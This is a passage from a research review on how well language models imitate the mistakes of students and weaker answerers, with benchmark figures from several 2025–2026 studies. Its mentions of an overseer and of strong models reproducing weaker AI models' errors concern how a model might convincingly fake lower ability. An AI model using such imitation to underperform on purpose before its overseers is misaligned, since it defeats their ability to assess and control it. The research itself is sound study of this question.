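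Xiong and colleagues also had models answer the medical questions themselves, and used each model's confidence in the correct answer to estimate how hard students would find the question. Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, was the most useful model on one exam, and Llama 3.1 70B was the most useful on the other. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was nearly useless on both. A model that answers almost everything correctly gives little indication of which questions are harder. Very weak models also did badly, probably because their errors had little to do with what students find hard.

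Imitating one particular learner probably takes training on real learners' behavior. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) describes a simulator trained this way. On a Brazilian exam, the weakest third of students scored 22%. Prompted models simulating these students scored about 80%, and the trained simulator scored 15%. Across three datasets, the trained simulator predicted whether a given student would get a given question right 75%, 61% and 63% of the time, compared with at most 53%, 52% and 48% for the other simulators. But students in these datasets were right about 83%, 57% and 39% of the time, so always guessing the more common outcome would score roughly 83%, 57% and 61%, which is better than the simulator on the first dataset and only slightly worse on the other two. The simulator reproduced each student's overall ability but was much less successful at predicting which questions that student would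 miss.

### Giving the right wrong answer

A model might predict a student's answers better if it knew why the student makes mistakes. In *Learning to Make Mistakes*, Ross and Andreas (2025) gave models a multiple-choice mathematics question and a description of a misconception, such as believing that the range of a list is its largest number. The model had to choose the answer that a student with that misconception would give. Expert teachers had written the wrong options and labeled the misconceptions behind them.

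| Model | Gives the correct answer | Gives the student's wrong answer | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 40.8% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% | 28% |

Every model was less accurate at imitation than at mathematics, by 21 to 34 percentage points, or 25% to 45% of its accuracy. The stronger models were still much better at imitation than the weaker ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were also better at the reverse task, inferring the misconception from the wrong answer. Training Llama on mistakes it had generated, filtered for consistency, raised its score only from 40.8% to 44.4%.

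An overseer would rarely have a description of the target's misconception and would have to infer it from past mistakes. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) tested this with simulated students, programs that each follow one documented faulty rule. In one example, the student evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and answers 13, apparently by taking the root of each part separately. The model then has to predict the student's answer for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The faulty rule gives 11, and the correct answer is about 8.5.

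Nine models with 4 to 120 billion parameters solved 66% of the problems correctly but predicted only 40% of the students' answers when the new problem took a different form. Seeing the student's working as well as the answer improved predictions by 3 to 15 points. Among the three large models that Chen and colleagues report separately, success at solving problems was a poor guide to success at predicting mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B solved 70.4% of the problems and predicted 34.6% of the mistakes, while gpt-oss-120b solved 65.0% and predicted 56.9%, and a Qwen model trained to reason solved 70.1% and predicted 56.4%. The two better predictors both reason before they answer, which may explain their advantage. They also did better with one worked mistake than with a description of the rule, so even a very short behavioral record can be useful to a capable predictor.

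Such a rule is easier to predict than most real answerers, because the program never slips and never learns. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, examined whether a model can keep up a mistake when someone challenges it. Seven models each played a student who had given a wrong answer. A teacher's reply then addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception, or said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers assume that a faithful imitation would switch to the correct answer mainly after the first kind of reply, and score the models accordingly:

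$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

$F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the rates of switching after targeted, misdirected and generic feedback. On the *MalruleLib* problems, gpt-oss-120b switched 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misdirected feedback and 93% after generic feedback, and scored about 0.02. Llama 3.1 8B switched 73%, 68% and 59% of the time, respectively, and scored 0.09. No model scored above 0.14 in any test. The models seem to solve the problem again when told that something is wrong, whatever the teacher says.

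Do and colleagues also report that more capable models were less faithful, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured capability by how often a model switched after generic feedback ($F_G$). The faithfulness score subtracts half of that rate, so a negative correlation is partly built in. Comparing models by size shows no such pattern. Qwen3-4B, the smallest, scored as low as the largest models, and Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt also left out the misconception, so a model had to infer it from the wrong answer before it could identify the relevant feedback.

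Fine-tuning on examples of students who changed their minds only for the right reason raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.56 on one dataset and 0.25 on the other. The failure therefore seems to come largely from prompted models' tendency to correct themselves, rather than from a fixed limit on what they can imitate.

### Predicting a group and predicting one answerer

The best evidence that general capability helps comes from a different kind of forecast. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human responses, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Models had to predict what share of a group chose each option. The score compares the forecast $Q$ with the real shares $P$ and with an even split $U$:

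$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, an even split is off by 20 points and a forecast of 62% and 38% is off by 8. The forecast scores 60 because its error is 60% smaller than the even split's. In practice, the researchers divided by the even split's average error over each dataset.

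The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than an even split. Within model families, scores generally rose with size. Scores also correlated at 0.939 with results on MMLU-Pro, but at only 0.48 with results on competition mathematics. The 0.939 comes from just eight models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99, though even 0.7 would be a strong correlation. More reasoning made little difference. Claude's score fell slightly to 39.5 when it reasoned first, and OpenAI's o4-mini gained only about one point from reasoning longer.

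This result is compatible with the failures at imitating students, because predicting a group's average is different from predicting one answerer's particular error. If 70% of people choose A, a model that predicts 70% has made a perfect forecast for SimBench. But if it had to predict each person's answer from that figure alone, its best guess would always be A, which is wrong for everyone who chooses B. Doing better would require information about the individual. Even among groups, all of the top five models predicted people of a particular age, religion or political leaning less accurately than the general population.

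Acquaye and colleagues found the same contrast within one experiment. Their simulated classes predicted quite well what share of students would get a question right, but the most popular wrong answer in the simulation matched the real one only 31% to 47% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong options would match a third of the time on questions with four options and a quarter of the time with five. The researchers put chance at 20% to 25%, which is too low because the correct answer can't be the most popular wrong one.

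Models can still write convincing mistakes. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models for programs that run but contain a logical error. Two of the researchers then examined 401 programs without knowing which came from students and which from Claude Sonnet 4, and the team concluded that the two kinds of error were indistinguishable in practice. They also measured realism by comparing each model-written program with the most similar of about 2,000 student submissions for the same problem. A model does well on that measure if its mistake resembles any student's, so this too tests knowledge about a population rather than about a particular student.

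There is little evidence on how well strong models reproduce the mistakes of weaker AI models. In an informal test from July 2026, newer models could approximate an older model's general level of ability but barely distinguished one named model from another.
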